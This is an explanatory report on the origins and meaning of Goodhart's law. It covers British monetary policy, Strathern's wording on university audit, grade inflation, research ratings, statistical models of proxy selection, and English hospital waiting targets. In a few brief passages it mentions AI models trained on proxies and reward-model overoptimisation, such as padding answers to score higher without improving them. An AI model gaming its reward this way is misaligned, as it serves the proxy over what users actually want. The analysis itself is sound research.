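# "When a measure becomes a target": Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law

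## Goodhart's 1975 remark and the British money supply

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy from 1968 to 1985, but the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this wording in a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities. She was reworking a line from an essay by Keith Hoskin. Goodhart's own remark dates from 1975 and concerns the money supply. Writers have since applied the law to very different subjects, most recently to AI models that developers train on a stand-in for what people want.

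In this report, a measure is a number or grade that people read as a sign of something else, as an employer reads a degree class as a sign of ability. A target is a value of a measure that someone tries to reach, or that others expect them to reach. The goal is the thing people want, which the measure stands for. A proxy is a measure that someone optimises in place of the goal because nobody can measure the goal directly. A statistical regularity is a relation between quantities found in past data. In the British case, the goal was low inflation with steady growth in incomes, the measure was the quantity of money, and the regularity was the relation between money, incomes and interest rates.

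### A stable demand for money

When Goodhart joined the Bank on a two-year secondment, most of its economists treated monetary policy as secondary to taxes and public spending. The International Monetary Fund, which was lending to Britain after the devaluation of 1967, disagreed, and it based its loan conditions on the assumption that one could predict how much money people would want to hold. Goodhart (1997) recalls in his memoir *Whither Now?* that the Bank asked him to find out whether this was true of Britain.

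The demand for money is the amount that people and firms choose to keep in cash and bank deposits, given their incomes and what they could earn by holding something else. Narrow money (M1) counts cash and current accounts. Broad money (£M3) adds interest-bearing deposits. Documents from the early 1970s use M3, a slightly wider total that included foreign-currency deposits. Goodhart remembers the relation of demand to incomes and returns as quite stable for both narrow and broad money. The Bank preferred the broad measure, largely because its staff could divide changes in it into components such as bank lending and government borrowing.

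The paper he published at the time was more guarded than the memoir. Goodhart and Crockett (1970), in *The importance of money*, called the link between money and interest rates "neither particularly strong nor stable". In the studies they surveyed, estimates of how much people would cut their money holdings if interest rates rose by a tenth, say from 4% to 4.4%, ranged from £150 million to £1,500 million, partly because the studies defined money differently. They also warned, in what reads like an early version of the law, that the past relationships had formed under a particular kind of policy, and that if the authorities abruptly changed the rules, "the old-established regularities might cease to apply".

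Until 1971 the Bank limited credit with ceilings on bank lending, while the big high-street banks ran a cartel that fixed the interest rates they paid and charged. That year, a reform called Competition and Credit Control abolished both. The Bank would now restrain borrowing by raising interest rates. It used Goodhart's research as one argument for the change, reasoning that if the demand for money was stable and fell when rates rose, interest rates could replace the ceilings.

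Goodhart (2014) reports in *Competition and Credit Control* that in February 1971 he advised colleagues to watch narrow money instead of M3, because the reform would move unpredictable sums in and out of M3, and these movements would mean little for the wider economy. One objection he listed to the switch was that M3 was "currently hallowed as the 'official index'". His advice reached the Treasury in a muted form, and M3 stayed in place.

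### The relation breaks

The equation failed within a couple of years of its estimation. The Bank took stock of the failure in 1974, in Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*. Its basic equation, in simplified form, was

ln M* = a + b ln Y + ln P − c ln(1 + r)

where M* is the money people want to hold, Y is real income, P is the price level and r is the interest rate on some alternative to money. Actual holdings then close a fixed fraction of the gap to M* each quarter. Hacche estimated the equation on data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, fed in the actual incomes, prices and interest rates of the next ten quarters, and compared the results with what happened. Broad money outgrew the prediction in nine of the ten quarters. In eight of them the miss was more than twice the equation's standard error, its typical miss on the older data. Chance alone should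 produce a miss of that size about one quarter in twenty. The equation for narrow money missed that badly only twice. From the third quarter of 1971 to the first quarter of 1974, narrow money grew by about 20% and broad money by about 75%.

Goodhart's explanation starts with the cartel. While it lasted, the gap between the rate banks charged on loans and the rate they paid on deposits never varied, so past data gave no evidence of what would happen if it did. After the reform, banks competed for market share by bidding for large deposits and issuing certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for a large sum left with a bank at a fixed rate. Private holdings of these certificates outside the banks rose from about £420 million in the third quarter of 1971 to £1,470 million at the end of 1972. Bank deposits had become a better investment, and people could hold more of them without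 planning to spend more.

At times the banks bid so hard for deposits that a deposit paid more than a loan cost. Companies could then profit by borrowing money and depositing it, which was called "round-tripping" or the "merry-go-round". Suppose a large company borrows £1 million at 10% and buys a certificate of deposit that pays 11%. After a year it has earned £110,000 in interest and paid £100,000, for a profit of £10,000. Broad money has risen by £1 million, though the company has spent none of the loan on equipment or staff. Narrow money is unchanged because it excludes certificates of deposit.

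A milder form of round-tripping arose when the gap was merely narrow, because a firm with both a deposit and an unused overdraft then had reason to pay its bills from the overdraft and leave the deposit alone. The Bank could order banks to lodge "special deposits" with it, which was supposed to leave them short of funds, but this made the problem worse by narrowing the gap further. A Treasury study that Goodhart quotes, covering six months of 1973, attributed only perhaps a third of the error in its lending forecast to round-tripping proper, and found that the underlying growth of credit was also stronger than expected.

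Critics offered a simpler explanation, that policy had been too lax. The economists Artis and Lewis argued in 1974 that the demand for money had not shifted and that the country had more money than people wanted to hold. Hacche asked why, in that case, no excess had appeared in narrow money, and why companies that supposedly had too much money kept borrowing more. He also pointed to Canada, where broad money had behaved in much the same way after a similar banking reform in 1967. Laxity alone does not easily explain the contrast between broad and narrow money, which is the best evidence for Goodhart's side. But when Hacche added the interest rate on certificates of deposit to the equation for broad money, it improved the equation without accounting for all of its errors.

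Goodhart concedes a good deal to the critics, writing in the memoir that, with hindsight, policy was "far too weak". Edward Heath, the prime minister, did not want to raise interest rates while he was asking firms to hold down prices, and by the end of 1973 rates were below inflation. Inflation then peaked at over 25%. Because broad money had surged before inflation did, most outside commentators concluded that it had been the right measure to watch. The two accounts are compatible, since the equation could have failed for Goodhart's reasons while interest rates were also too low.

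### Target or indicator?

Sources differ on whether broad money was a target in 1972 and 1973. The memoir treats it as the Bank's preferred indicator. *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2010), a history by an economist who had worked under Goodhart, dates the first published targets to 1976, for M3 in July and £M3 in December.

But chancellors had already mentioned objectives for money in Budget speeches, including growth of 3% a quarter in 1971. Needham, in *The 1981 Budget*, also documents from the archives that the chancellor accepted an unpublished target of 20% growth in M3 for the financial year 1972/73. The figure came directly from the Bank's demand-for-money equations, as the growth in money needed for the government's planned expansion without a large rise in interest rates. M3 grew by 27%. The unpublished target for the following year was no more than 15%, and M3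 grew by 25%.

So there was a target, but only a handful of politicians and officials knew of it. The companies and banks whose behaviour made the equation fail were pursuing profit and market share, and could hardly have been trying to meet or avoid a target they had never seen. According to Needham, Heath cared far more about his public target for economic growth.

Britain had kept its target secret while it relied on the regularity. By 1976 it had a published target, although its officials had stopped trusting the regularity. They wanted the published figure to reassure markets and restrain public spending. Bank staff reported internally in 1977 that they could find no simple equation for M3, although Hotson notes that the one for M1 had stayed reasonably stable.

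### The remark in Sydney

In July 1975 Goodhart spoke at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. He had noticed that estimated demand-for-money relations had failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the failure was almost always worst for whichever measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He drew from this what he called Goodhart's Law: any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it ...". *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* traces the first reference to the law to one of his two conference papers. *Problems of Monetary Management*, the 1984 reprint of that paper, describes the attempt to run the 1971 system as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

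The evidence across countries is thin. Goodhart (2025), in *Goodhart's law*, his entry in the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Central Banking*, says the remark rested on "some limited empirical observation" and no deeper analysis. The way central banks chose their targets could also explain the pattern. According to the entry, they tended to choose the measure whose relation with incomes had been most stable up to then. The best record among several candidates is usually due partly to luck, which does not carry over, so the chosen relation would tend to deteriorate most even if nobody changed their behaviour. This explanation fits Britain less well, because the Bank picked broad money largely for its convenient accounting, and because one can trace how the reform changed what banks and companies did.

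The entry also uses "targets", which are chosen, where the memoir has "indicator". The memoir's word fits the dates better, because West Germany published its first monetary target only in late 1974, and the United States, Switzerland and Canada followed in 1975, after most of the trouble Goodhart was describing.

A later British episode comes closer to people distorting a number under pressure. At the end of 1973 the Bank introduced the "corset", a scheme Goodhart designed to penalise banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. It worked well at first, but when the Bank brought it back later in the decade, banks were readier to move business off their balance sheets, where it did not count towards £M3. In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government made a target for £M3 the centrepiece of its economic strategy, and the corset ended that summer. Bank staff expected the returning business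 to raise £M3 by a little over 2% in a month, but it rose by nearly 5%. The growth in £M3 that followed brought no similar surge in incomes. The target cannot fully explain this, because the end of exchange controls in 1979 had also unsettled banking.

Goodhart has always played down his law. In the memoir he calls it a "jocular footnote" and finds it slightly odd to owe his public reputation to it. In the encyclopedia it is a "humorous, throwaway line". Radix UK's *Big data*, a think-tank article, reports him saying that he is better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of more serious papers.

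Goodhart has not quoted his remark consistently either. *Whither Now?* puts it in quotation marks and gives a page reference to the 1984 reprint, but the wording differs from the version he gives in the encyclopedia. In *Whither Now?*, "a government" "seeks to rely on" the regularity, which "will collapse", whereas in the encyclopedia it will only "tend to". The original hedge was worth keeping, since a few years of trouble in a handful of countries can support a tendency at most.

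Goodhart's law is related to the Lucas critique, which the American economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Relations estimated from past data reflect how people behaved under the policies of the time. If the policy changes, people change their behavior, so the old relations are a bad guide to the new policy's effects. Goodhart thinks his law captures the core of this, though he grants that his own remark was a quip and that Lucas supplied the analysis. He also considers his law more general because it covers the behavior of the authorities. Once they have set a target, they want to show success, so they may change their own conduct or ignore manipulation by those they regulate. In the same entry, he treats Strathern's sentence as a restatement of his own idea.

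## Strathern's 1997 paper and where her sentence came from

Strathern first gave her paper as a lecture at Girton College, Cambridge, on 11 March 1997, then adapted it for the journal *European Review* as *‘Improving ratings’* (1997). Her subject was the "audit explosion", a phrase from the title of a 1994 pamphlet by Michael Power. Audit here means the procedures officials use to check and rate an institution's performance. Strathern had been subject to them herself. In *Comment on Fochler and de Rijcke’s “Implicated in the indicator game?”*, Strathern (2017) recalls that she had only just become a head of department at Manchester when the first national assessment of university research took place in 1986.

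### From marking students to rating universities

Strathern traces audit to Cambridge's own examinations, in passages that a blog post, *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*, reprints at length. Cambridge developed written and oral examinations during the eighteenth century. In 1792, someone proposed that examiners give every answer a numerical mark, so that the best candidate would emerge as "Number One". Because the results were written down, people could also inspect them later. "With measurement came a new morality of attainment", Strathern writes, since people who can measure performance can also set targets for it.

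A mark of 70 records how one student did, but it also gives the next student a target and tutors a standard to demand. Strathern, following Hoskin, calls this a conflation of "is" and "ought", and treats it as one of the roots of modern accountability. On this account, universities helped invent the practices that officials later applied to them, whereas the usual story is that bureaucrats imposed them from outside.

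By the 1990s officials were examining institutions as well as students. Under Teaching Quality Assessment they rated each department on how it organised its teaching and examining, rather than on what its students had learned. Under the Research Assessment Exercise, panels of academics rated each department's publications, but also gave credit for a good "research culture". Strathern compares this to giving exam candidates marks for bringing their pencils, or penalising them because the room was stuffy.

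Her larger complaint is that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". In a letter to *The Times Higher Education Supplement*, Strathern wrote more bluntly that performance indicators "themselves generate activities", and that universities would put resources into scoring well on them instead of into teaching or research. Wright (2008), in *Measurements and Distortions*, a review of British research assessment, reports that many older universities expected academics to spend 40% of their time on teaching and 60% on research. The record-keeping for research audits had no allocation of its own, so academics had to do it in their research time.

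### What a 2.1 tells an employer

Strathern's sentence appears on page 308, in the middle of this history, and she follows it immediately with an example from British universities, which sort honours degrees into firsts, upper seconds (2.1s), lower seconds (2.2s) and thirds. She writes that the more people expect a 2.1, "the poorer it becomes as a discriminator of individual performances".

This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose 100 graduates apply for a job, and the employer rejects everyone without a 2.1 or better. If half of graduates get at least a 2.1, the employer has about 50 applications left to read. If 80% do, about 80 are left, even if the whole increase came from students learning more.

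Information theory puts a number on the loss. If a fraction p of graduates clear the bar, then finding out whether a particular graduate cleared it provides, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, where one bit is what you learn from the result of a fair coin toss. A bar that 50% clear carries 1 bit. A bar that 80% clear carries about 0.72. The average hides a lopsided change, though, because a pass and a fail stop being equally informative.

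| Share who clear the bar | Bits from learning of a pass | Bits from learning of a fail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 4.32 | 0.29 |

As 2.1s become common, having one reveals less about a graduate, so it is a poor way to find the best applicants. But lacking one reveals more, and recruiters can still reject the minority without one, which may be part of why they go on using the 2.1.

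So the example supports a narrower claim than the sentence before it. If students really have improved, a 2.1 is still a good measure of whether someone reached the standard. It has become less useful only to employers who want to rank the people who reached it.

British degree results moved in the direction Strathern described. The article *University degrees* puts the share of candidates achieving an upper second at 61% in 2007/08 and 66% when it was published. These figures presumably include firsts. By the formula above, the information carried by the upper-second bar fell from 0.96 bits to 0.92, too little for a recruiter to notice. The rise matters more as a sign of what students and examiners were doing.

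What they were doing is disputed. The same article offers an innocent explanation. By then most recruiters were screening out applicants without a 2.1, so students worked harder to get one, and lecturers became better at explaining how to turn a 2.2 performance into a 2.1. The less innocent possibility is that examination boards had become more generous. The 2.1 has become a target in both explanations, but in the first the target improved students' performance.

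Another possible explanation is that universities were admitting better-prepared students. The Office for Students, which regulates English universities, tests for this by comparing the rise in firsts and 2.1s with the rise that students' entry qualifications would predict. Any rise beyond that prediction looks like inflation. HEPI's *Why we should continue to measure ‘grade inflation’* (2024), an article from a higher-education think tank, complains that nobody seems to expect universities to add value to the students they admit. It likens judging a university by its entry requirements, as university guides do, to judging a hospital by how well its patients are on admission. The regulator's test has a related weakness, because a university that taught its students unusually well would also produce an unexplained rise, which would count against it. Entry grades can't show whether such a rise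 comes from better teaching or softer marking. That would take a separate test of what graduates know, marked to a fixed standard.

An opinion piece in Times Higher Education reached Strathern's conclusion without accusing anyone of manipulating marks. It argued that if a 2.1 became the norm, the system would defeat itself, because employers would demand another reliable way to tell applicants apart. It proposed replacing the single grade with a fuller record of each student's work.

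### Research ratings

The Research Assessment Exercise raises a similar puzzle, with much more money at stake. Panels graded each department on a seven-point scale: 1, 2, 3b, 3a, 4, 5 and 5*. Times Higher Education's *A high five for British research* (2001) reports that 23% of the researchers in the 1992 exercise worked in departments graded in the top two. The share rose to 31% in 1996 and 55% in 2001.

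A rising pass rate reduces a measure's power to discriminate only once more than half of people pass. The share of researchers above the line between grades 4 and 5 rose from 23% to 31% and then to 55% in 2001, so the information the line carried rose from 0.78 bits to 0.89 and then to 0.99. It divided researchers more evenly in 2001 than ever before. The line below grade 4 is a better example for Strathern, because 80% of researchers were above it by 2001, which left it with 0.72 bits.

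The government had a different difficulty, because it wanted the grades to direct money to a few departments. According to Wright, paying every department at the existing rate for its improved grade would have cost an extra £206 million, but the ministry provided £30 million. The funding councils protected departments with a 5 or 5*, cut the rate for those with a 4 and ended basic research funding below that. (A table in Wright's paper still shows about a tenth of the money going to the lower grades, so their funding may not have ended completely.) The University of Westminster's *research assessment exercise 2001* shows that its psychologists improved as intended, rising one grade at each assessment from 2 to 3b to 3a, but still finished just below the new cutoff.

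Research chiefs insisted in 2001 that research had improved as much as the grades. The best evidence on their side is a check by 290 overseas experts, who reviewed the judgements behind the top two grades and, by Wright's account, rejected only nine. Ritchie (2001), in *Academics have learned to play funding game too well*, disagreed in a newspaper column, comparing British universities to Garrison Keillor's fictional town where all the children are above average. In 2004 a House of Commons committee also complained of "game-playing" by universities. According to Times Higher Education's *Eleventh Report of the UK House of Commons Select Committee* (2004), the committee expected a new system, which would give each department a profile of grades instead of a single one, to reduce the practice but not end it.

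Both sides could be right, because universities chose which staff to submit. A department of 20 might have ten people who do excellent research and ten who do ordinary research. With the same research, it would get a middling grade if it submitted all 20 but might get a 5 if it submitted only the best ten, and overseas experts who read the smaller submission would agree that the work deserved it. The exercise did publish a letter beside each grade to show what proportion of staff a department had entered, but readers who looked only at the number would have missed it. The median letter in 1996 was D, meaning 40–59%.

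England's funding council conceded that any assessment that mattered so much to universities "will distort the very thing it intends to measure". But this can happen without a financial incentive. Wright notes that departments also got consistently high scores in Teaching Quality Assessment, although the government had decided to fund teaching by student numbers rather than those scores.

Strathern returned to the subject twenty years after her lecture, when assessors had begun to reward universities for the "impact" of their research. She thinks the word is demeaned once it becomes an indicator. Only effects on people outside the research counted, so a scholar who used new findings in teaching, or changed how colleagues thought, had made no impact in the official sense. She also repeats an anecdote that one research council was overwhelmed by the high quality of the impact reports it received,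 and wonders in brackets whether the quality was uniform. If it was, this would be the 2.1 problem again. The narrowing of the word is a separate problem because it changes what academics are trying to achieve, which honest marking would not correct.

### Hoskin's version and his objection

Strathern took the idea from Keith Hoskin's chapter "The 'awful idea of accountability'", published the year before. Hoskin stated Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", and thought people were coming to recognise it as "one of the overriding laws of our times". The words "measure" and "target" are therefore his. Strathern made the line easier to remember and slightly weaker. She dropped "every" and replaced "becomes a bad measure" with "ceases to be a good measure". Her wording suits the 2.1 better, because a measure that is no longer good may be merely uninformative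 rather than misleading.

Strathern attributed the name "Goodhart's law" to Hoskin. She credited Goodhart himself only with the observation that monetary controls prompt people to invent new devices to get round them.

As the law became popular, Hoskin's reservation about it was largely overlooked. The law describes a measure that works well until someone makes it a target. Hoskin argued that measures of human performance never had this first stage, because targets were built into them from the start. For example, an examination mark already implies that a higher one would be better. He called the law the "inevitable corollary" of accountability, which he regarded as a modern invention.

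The history behind this comes from an earlier article, Hoskin and Macve's *Accounting and the Examination* (1986). Italian merchants were keeping sophisticated accounts by the fourteenth century. They used them to track debts and goods and to supervise subordinates, but worked out profits only incidentally, and even large businesses in the eighteenth century might go years without striking a balance. The accounts were a record of what had happened, and nobody used them to set goals for the next year. Hoskin and Macve argue that this changed around 1800, when written examinations and numerical marks made individuals "calculable". Managers then applied the same methods to business, apparently first on the American railroads. The argument draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that an examination is a way of both recording facts about people and judging them against a norm.

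The merchants' books suggest that a measure can exist for centuries without being much of a target. Hoskin's objection is about measures of people, but even there it seems too strong. The funding councils used the research grades to allocate 14% of their research budget in 1986, 30% in 1989 and all of it from 1992. Academics surely wanted a good grade in 1986, so Hoskin is right that the grade was a target from the start, but far more depended on it by 1992. If a measure is equally a target throughout its life, that cannot explain why it goes wrong at a particular time. "Becomes a target" makes more sense as a matter of degree, with the pressure rising as more depends on the number.

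### How Goodhart got the credit

For some years, people who repeated the sentence credited its origins correctly. McIntyre (2000), a web page at Cambridge's department of applied mathematics last updated in October 2001, gave Goodhart's law as stated in *Pears Cyclopaedia* and Goodhart's own book, and noted that Strathern, "following Hoskin", had restated it "more succinctly and more generally". McIntyre also compared the law to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because measuring a system usually disturbs it. The comparison misplaces the cause. Students respond to what employers and universities do with their marks, and would have no reason to study differently if they never heard about the marks.

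Other writers conflated the versions. Tes' *Help measurement junkies to kick habit*, an article about school targets, describes Goodhart as "a banker who first noticed the curious effects of target-setting" and gives punctual trains as the best-known example. The economist John Kay was closer to Strathern's meaning but did not credit her. *The law that explains the folly of bank regulation* (Kay, 2012) says Goodhart suggested that any measure adopted as a target loses the information that made it seem relevant.

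In *when not to measure*, ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, mistakenly presents Strathern's words as "Goodhart's law from the 1970s". The same sentence corrects the false attribution of a saying about counting to Einstein. A blog post about research metrics, *Every attempt to manage academia makes it worse*, quotes her sentence as the law itself and praises it as the most succinct statement of the problem. Some AI papers do much the same.

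The mistake is easy to make because Strathern herself names Goodhart two sentences after the famous line. Anyone who copies only the line and the name omits her example of a 2.1, which comes between them. Even *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*, which credits Strathern and quotes her at length, drops "a 2.1" from the example without marking the cut, so she seems to be discussing examination performance in general.

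The blog post *goodharts law* (2018) reproduces an account in which Goodhart says that others made his remark a serious part of the social sciences, partly because it seemed simpler than the Lucas critique. He refers readers to Wikipedia for Hoskin's part in extending it beyond economics.

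## How the two statements differ

Goodhart holds that Strathern "restated the same concept" as his own. Side by side, the two statements differ in every part.

| | Goodhart's remark | Strathern's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| What fails | A relation between quantities in past data | One measure's power to inform |
| What sets it off | Pressure on the relation "for control purposes" | The measure becoming a target |
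| How strongly | It "will tend to collapse" | It "ceases to be a good measure" |
| Who reacts | Unstated; in Britain, banks and companies | Unstated; in the example of the 2.1, students and perhaps examiners |

Goodhart's remark covers any regularity that someone relies on for control, even if nobody treats the quantities in it as measures of anything else. Strathern's sentence is about a single measure and what people can learn from it. A regularity often breaks down at the same time as a measure becomes less informative, because a measure is informative only if it is related to what people want to know. When broad money lost its old relation to incomes and interest rates, the Bank could also learn less about future spending from the growth of broad money.

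Either statement's condition can also be met without the other's. A government can announce a target and do nothing to anyone who misses it, which meets Strathern's condition but puts little pressure on anything. In Britain in 1972 and 1973, the Bank of England met Goodhart's condition by relying on the regularity, but the companies that disrupted it knew of no target for money.

Read strictly, Strathern's "ceases" allows no exceptions, so a single measure that stays informative as a target would refute her statement. Goodhart's "will tend to collapse" could be true despite many exceptions, which makes his statement safer but harder to test.

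Neither statement mentions anyone reacting, though Goodhart adds this when he compares his law with the Lucas critique. That addition makes his law very similar to Strathern's, but without it some cases fit only one of the two statements.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to build windmills. Too many windmills in one area slow the wind, and the model stops working there. The regularity has collapsed because someone used it for control, as Goodhart would expect. But nobody made wind speed a target, and a wind gauge on the site is still accurate.

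If students really did improve, employers learn less from a 2.1 even though its relation to what students know still holds. Goodhart is right that the two ideas overlap a good deal, but Strathern's own example can fit her statement without fitting his.

### Losing information and doing harm

People use Strathern's sentence to make two claims. The first, which is what she wrote, is that a measure stops being informative once it becomes a target. The second is that pursuing the measure damages the goal. Her sentence does not include this claim, although she believed that audit damaged universities.

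The American social scientist Donald Campbell made both claims at once. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts what it is meant to monitor. Manheim (2023) writes in *Building less-flawed metrics* that Campbell "seems to have discovered the concept first". Manheim and Garrabrant had already called his precedence arguable, citing a 2018 article by Jeffery Rodamar.

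A simple model illustrates how the two statements differ. Let G be the goal, such as applicants' ability, and let M be the measure, such as their test score. Suppose M = G + error, where G and the error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Among all applicants, the correlation between M and G is 0.71.

If an employer keeps only the roughly 2.3% of applicants whose M is more than two standard deviations above the mean, the correlation between M and G in this group is only about 0.32. M then accounts for about a tenth of the variation in G, compared with half among all applicants. But the group's average G is about 1.7, against 0 for all applicants. If the employer keeps only the top one in a million by M, the correlation drops to about 0.19 and average G rises to about 3.5. Selecting on M serves the goal very well,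 even though M becomes much less informative about the people who remain.

Goodhart's regularity also still holds. At every level of M, an extra point of M predicts an extra half point of G. The correlation falls because the remaining scores are close together, so the differences between them are weak evidence of who is better.

### When the goal falls

The model looks less reassuring when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are.

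Suppose 10,000 people take a test that is marked out of 100 and tracks ability well, but a clerical error adds 1,000 points to ten scores at random. An employer who hires the top thousand gets 990 people who earned their places. One who hires only the top ten gets the people with the faulty scores, who are on average no better than the whole field, so the stricter selection loses the benefit of testing.

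El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same pattern when G can take any value between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution. As selection on M tightens, average G rises at first, then drops sharply back to its level without selection. With an exponential error, which has a thinner tail, average G levels off instead.

If the error is independent of the goal, selection can't lower average G, because a higher G always improves the chance of passing the cutoff. Selection can lower average G only if the error depends on the goal. For example, if the ten weakest candidates forged the top ten scores, an employer who hired the ten highest scorers would hire the ten weakest candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the error averages zero at every level of G but has its heaviest tail where G is lowest, so average G falls without limit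 as selection tightens.

They also offer a rule of thumb. If M and G have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% may be counterproductive, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule assumes heavy-tailed errors and is much too pessimistic for normal ones. It can be too pessimistic even for heavy-tailed errors. In one of their examples, where the goal is also heavy-tailed, the rule would have stopped selection at about the top 0.4%, but a strong effect appeared only at around the top one in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the correlation approaches 1 as selection tightens, so selection pressure makes M a better measure.

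El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommendation system shows that a measure can correlate strongly with a goal and still be a poor target. The measure was users' predicted satisfaction, assuming their tastes drifted slowly towards whatever the system had shown them. The goal was the satisfaction of users whose tastes drifted faster. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang chose the numbers themselves, so the simulation shows only that this can happen.

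Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, describe four possible outcomes. In the benign form, the correlation between the measure and the goal fades to zero, but the goal still rises to its maximum, as it does with normally distributed errors. In the weak form, the goal stays below its maximum. In the strong form, it falls to its minimum. There is no Goodhart effect when the measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. Strathern's sentence, taken literally, is already true in the benign form.

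The two papers use "strong" differently. In the 2024 paper, it means that M and G become negatively correlated among the top cases. This includes the example where average G merely returns to its starting point, which is weak under the 2025 definitions. The papers also write the model with different signs. The 2024 paper has M = G + ξ, where ξ is the error. The 2025 paper introduces the model as G = M + ξ but proves its results for M = G + ξ. In those results, a positive ξ means the measure overstates the goal.

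The 2025 paper's main advance is to let the error depend on the goal G in cases with exact solutions. With normal distributions this changes little, and the effect stays benign if the goal varies more than the error. In a second case, G is always positive and the error tends to be largest when G is near zero. Average G then shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the threshold for M and a larger b means a lighter tail. If b is 3, doubling the threshold cuts average G to a quarter. Oddly, average G falls faster when the tail is lighter. Large errors are then rarer, so those that occur come with even smaller values of G.

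### Four mechanisms

The model covers selection, in which someone picks from cases that already exist. Manheim and Garrabrant add what happens when people change the cases. They distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect proxy also means choosing for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: extreme values of the proxy lie outside the range where anyone observed the relation. Very tall people, Manheim notes, tend to be less well coordinated than moderately tall ones.
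- Causal: someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal. If good answers are long because they are informative, padding them makes them longer but no better, an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).
- Adversarial: other people exploit the proxy for their own ends. The British in India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

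The regressional mechanism fits Strathern's sentence but not Goodhart's remark. This is the mechanism in the model with normal errors, where M is less informative about G among the top cases even though the relation between them has not changed. The extremal and causal mechanisms fit Goodhart's remark, because a relation from past data stops holding, and they also fit Strathern's sentence if the proxy was a target. The windmills, an example of the causal mechanism, fit only Goodhart's remark. The adversarial mechanism fits both statements best, and it is probably what most people have in mind when they quote either. Manheim and Garrabrant admit that their categories "do not match what was originally discussed".

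They also call the regressional mechanism unavoidable, whereas *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes!"). Both are right about different things. An employer who knows how noisy the test is can expect G to be half of M and will not be disappointed on average, but still can't tell which high scorers were lucky.

### Hospital waiting times

Strathern's word "ceases" makes a claim about what happens in practice. English hospitals provide a test of it, because they were under unusually heavy pressure to meet targets. In 2000 the government told hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS) that by March 2001 no patient should wait more than 18 months for a non-emergency admission. The limit then fell in stages to six months by December 2005. Officials also published a rating of zero to three stars for each NHS trust, an organisation that runs one or more hospitals. Six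 of the 12 trusts with no stars in 2001 lost their chief executives, and critics called the regime "targets and terror".

Scotland and Wales ran their own health services by then. They also had targets for waiting times, but missing them had few consequences for managers, and people in Wales believed that failure brought extra money. By Strathern's wording, waiting time had become a target in all three countries, but only England put much pressure on it.

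Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared changes in waiting times in England and Scotland over the same years, so that anything affecting both countries equally would cancel out. Relative to Scotland, the share of patients on England's waiting list who had waited over six months fell by about 20%, the share over nine months by about 35%, and the share over a year by about 60%.

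They then repeated the comparison with hospital discharge records, which neither government used to check performance against the targets, and got very similar estimates. If English hospitals had merely doctored the official count, these records should have shown little or no gain. Within England, however, the discharge records show a less clear decline than the published figures, possibly because the official count left out time during which a hospital had suspended a patient from the list.

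Scotland's published figures were arguably worse. They showed almost nobody waiting more than a year, but they left out patients with special codes, given for example to those who had turned down a treatment date or whose treatment had low priority. These patients made up 28% of the Scottish list in December 2002. Once Propper and colleagues added them back, Scotland had many long waits, which suggests that a measure can mislead without much pressure on it.

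Hospitals could still have shortened waits by neglecting something else. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, looked for this and found little evidence of it. The average wait fell by 13 days relative to Scotland, and the wait that only a tenth of patients exceeded fell by 55 days. Hospitals admitted 11% more non-emergency patients. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell relative to Scotland, overall and among heart-attack patients, and did not change significantly among emergency patients as a whole.

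Hospitals under more pressure suspended and removed more patients from their waiting lists. For each extra percentage point of a hospital's list at risk of breaching the target, suspensions rose by about 2% and removals by about 2.5%. The study found no sign that this harmed patients, but its death rates cover only treated patients, so it could have missed harm to people who left the list without being treated.

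A comparison with Wales gives a similar result. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming and shaming*, estimate that in a typical English trust the 18-, 15- and 12-month targets each cut the number of patients waiting beyond the limit to zero. The nine-month target cut the number waiting between nine and 12 months by 67%. They also found that hospitals at first treated the longest waiters sooner by making others wait longer. Without this, the average wait would have been up to a month shorter in the first two years, but the effect had gone by the fourth. Propper and colleagues found no such reordering, though they looked mainly at urgent cases and complications. Either way, patients did wait less, and waiting time remained a fairly good measure for years after it became a target, which refutes "ceases to be a good measure" as a universal rule.

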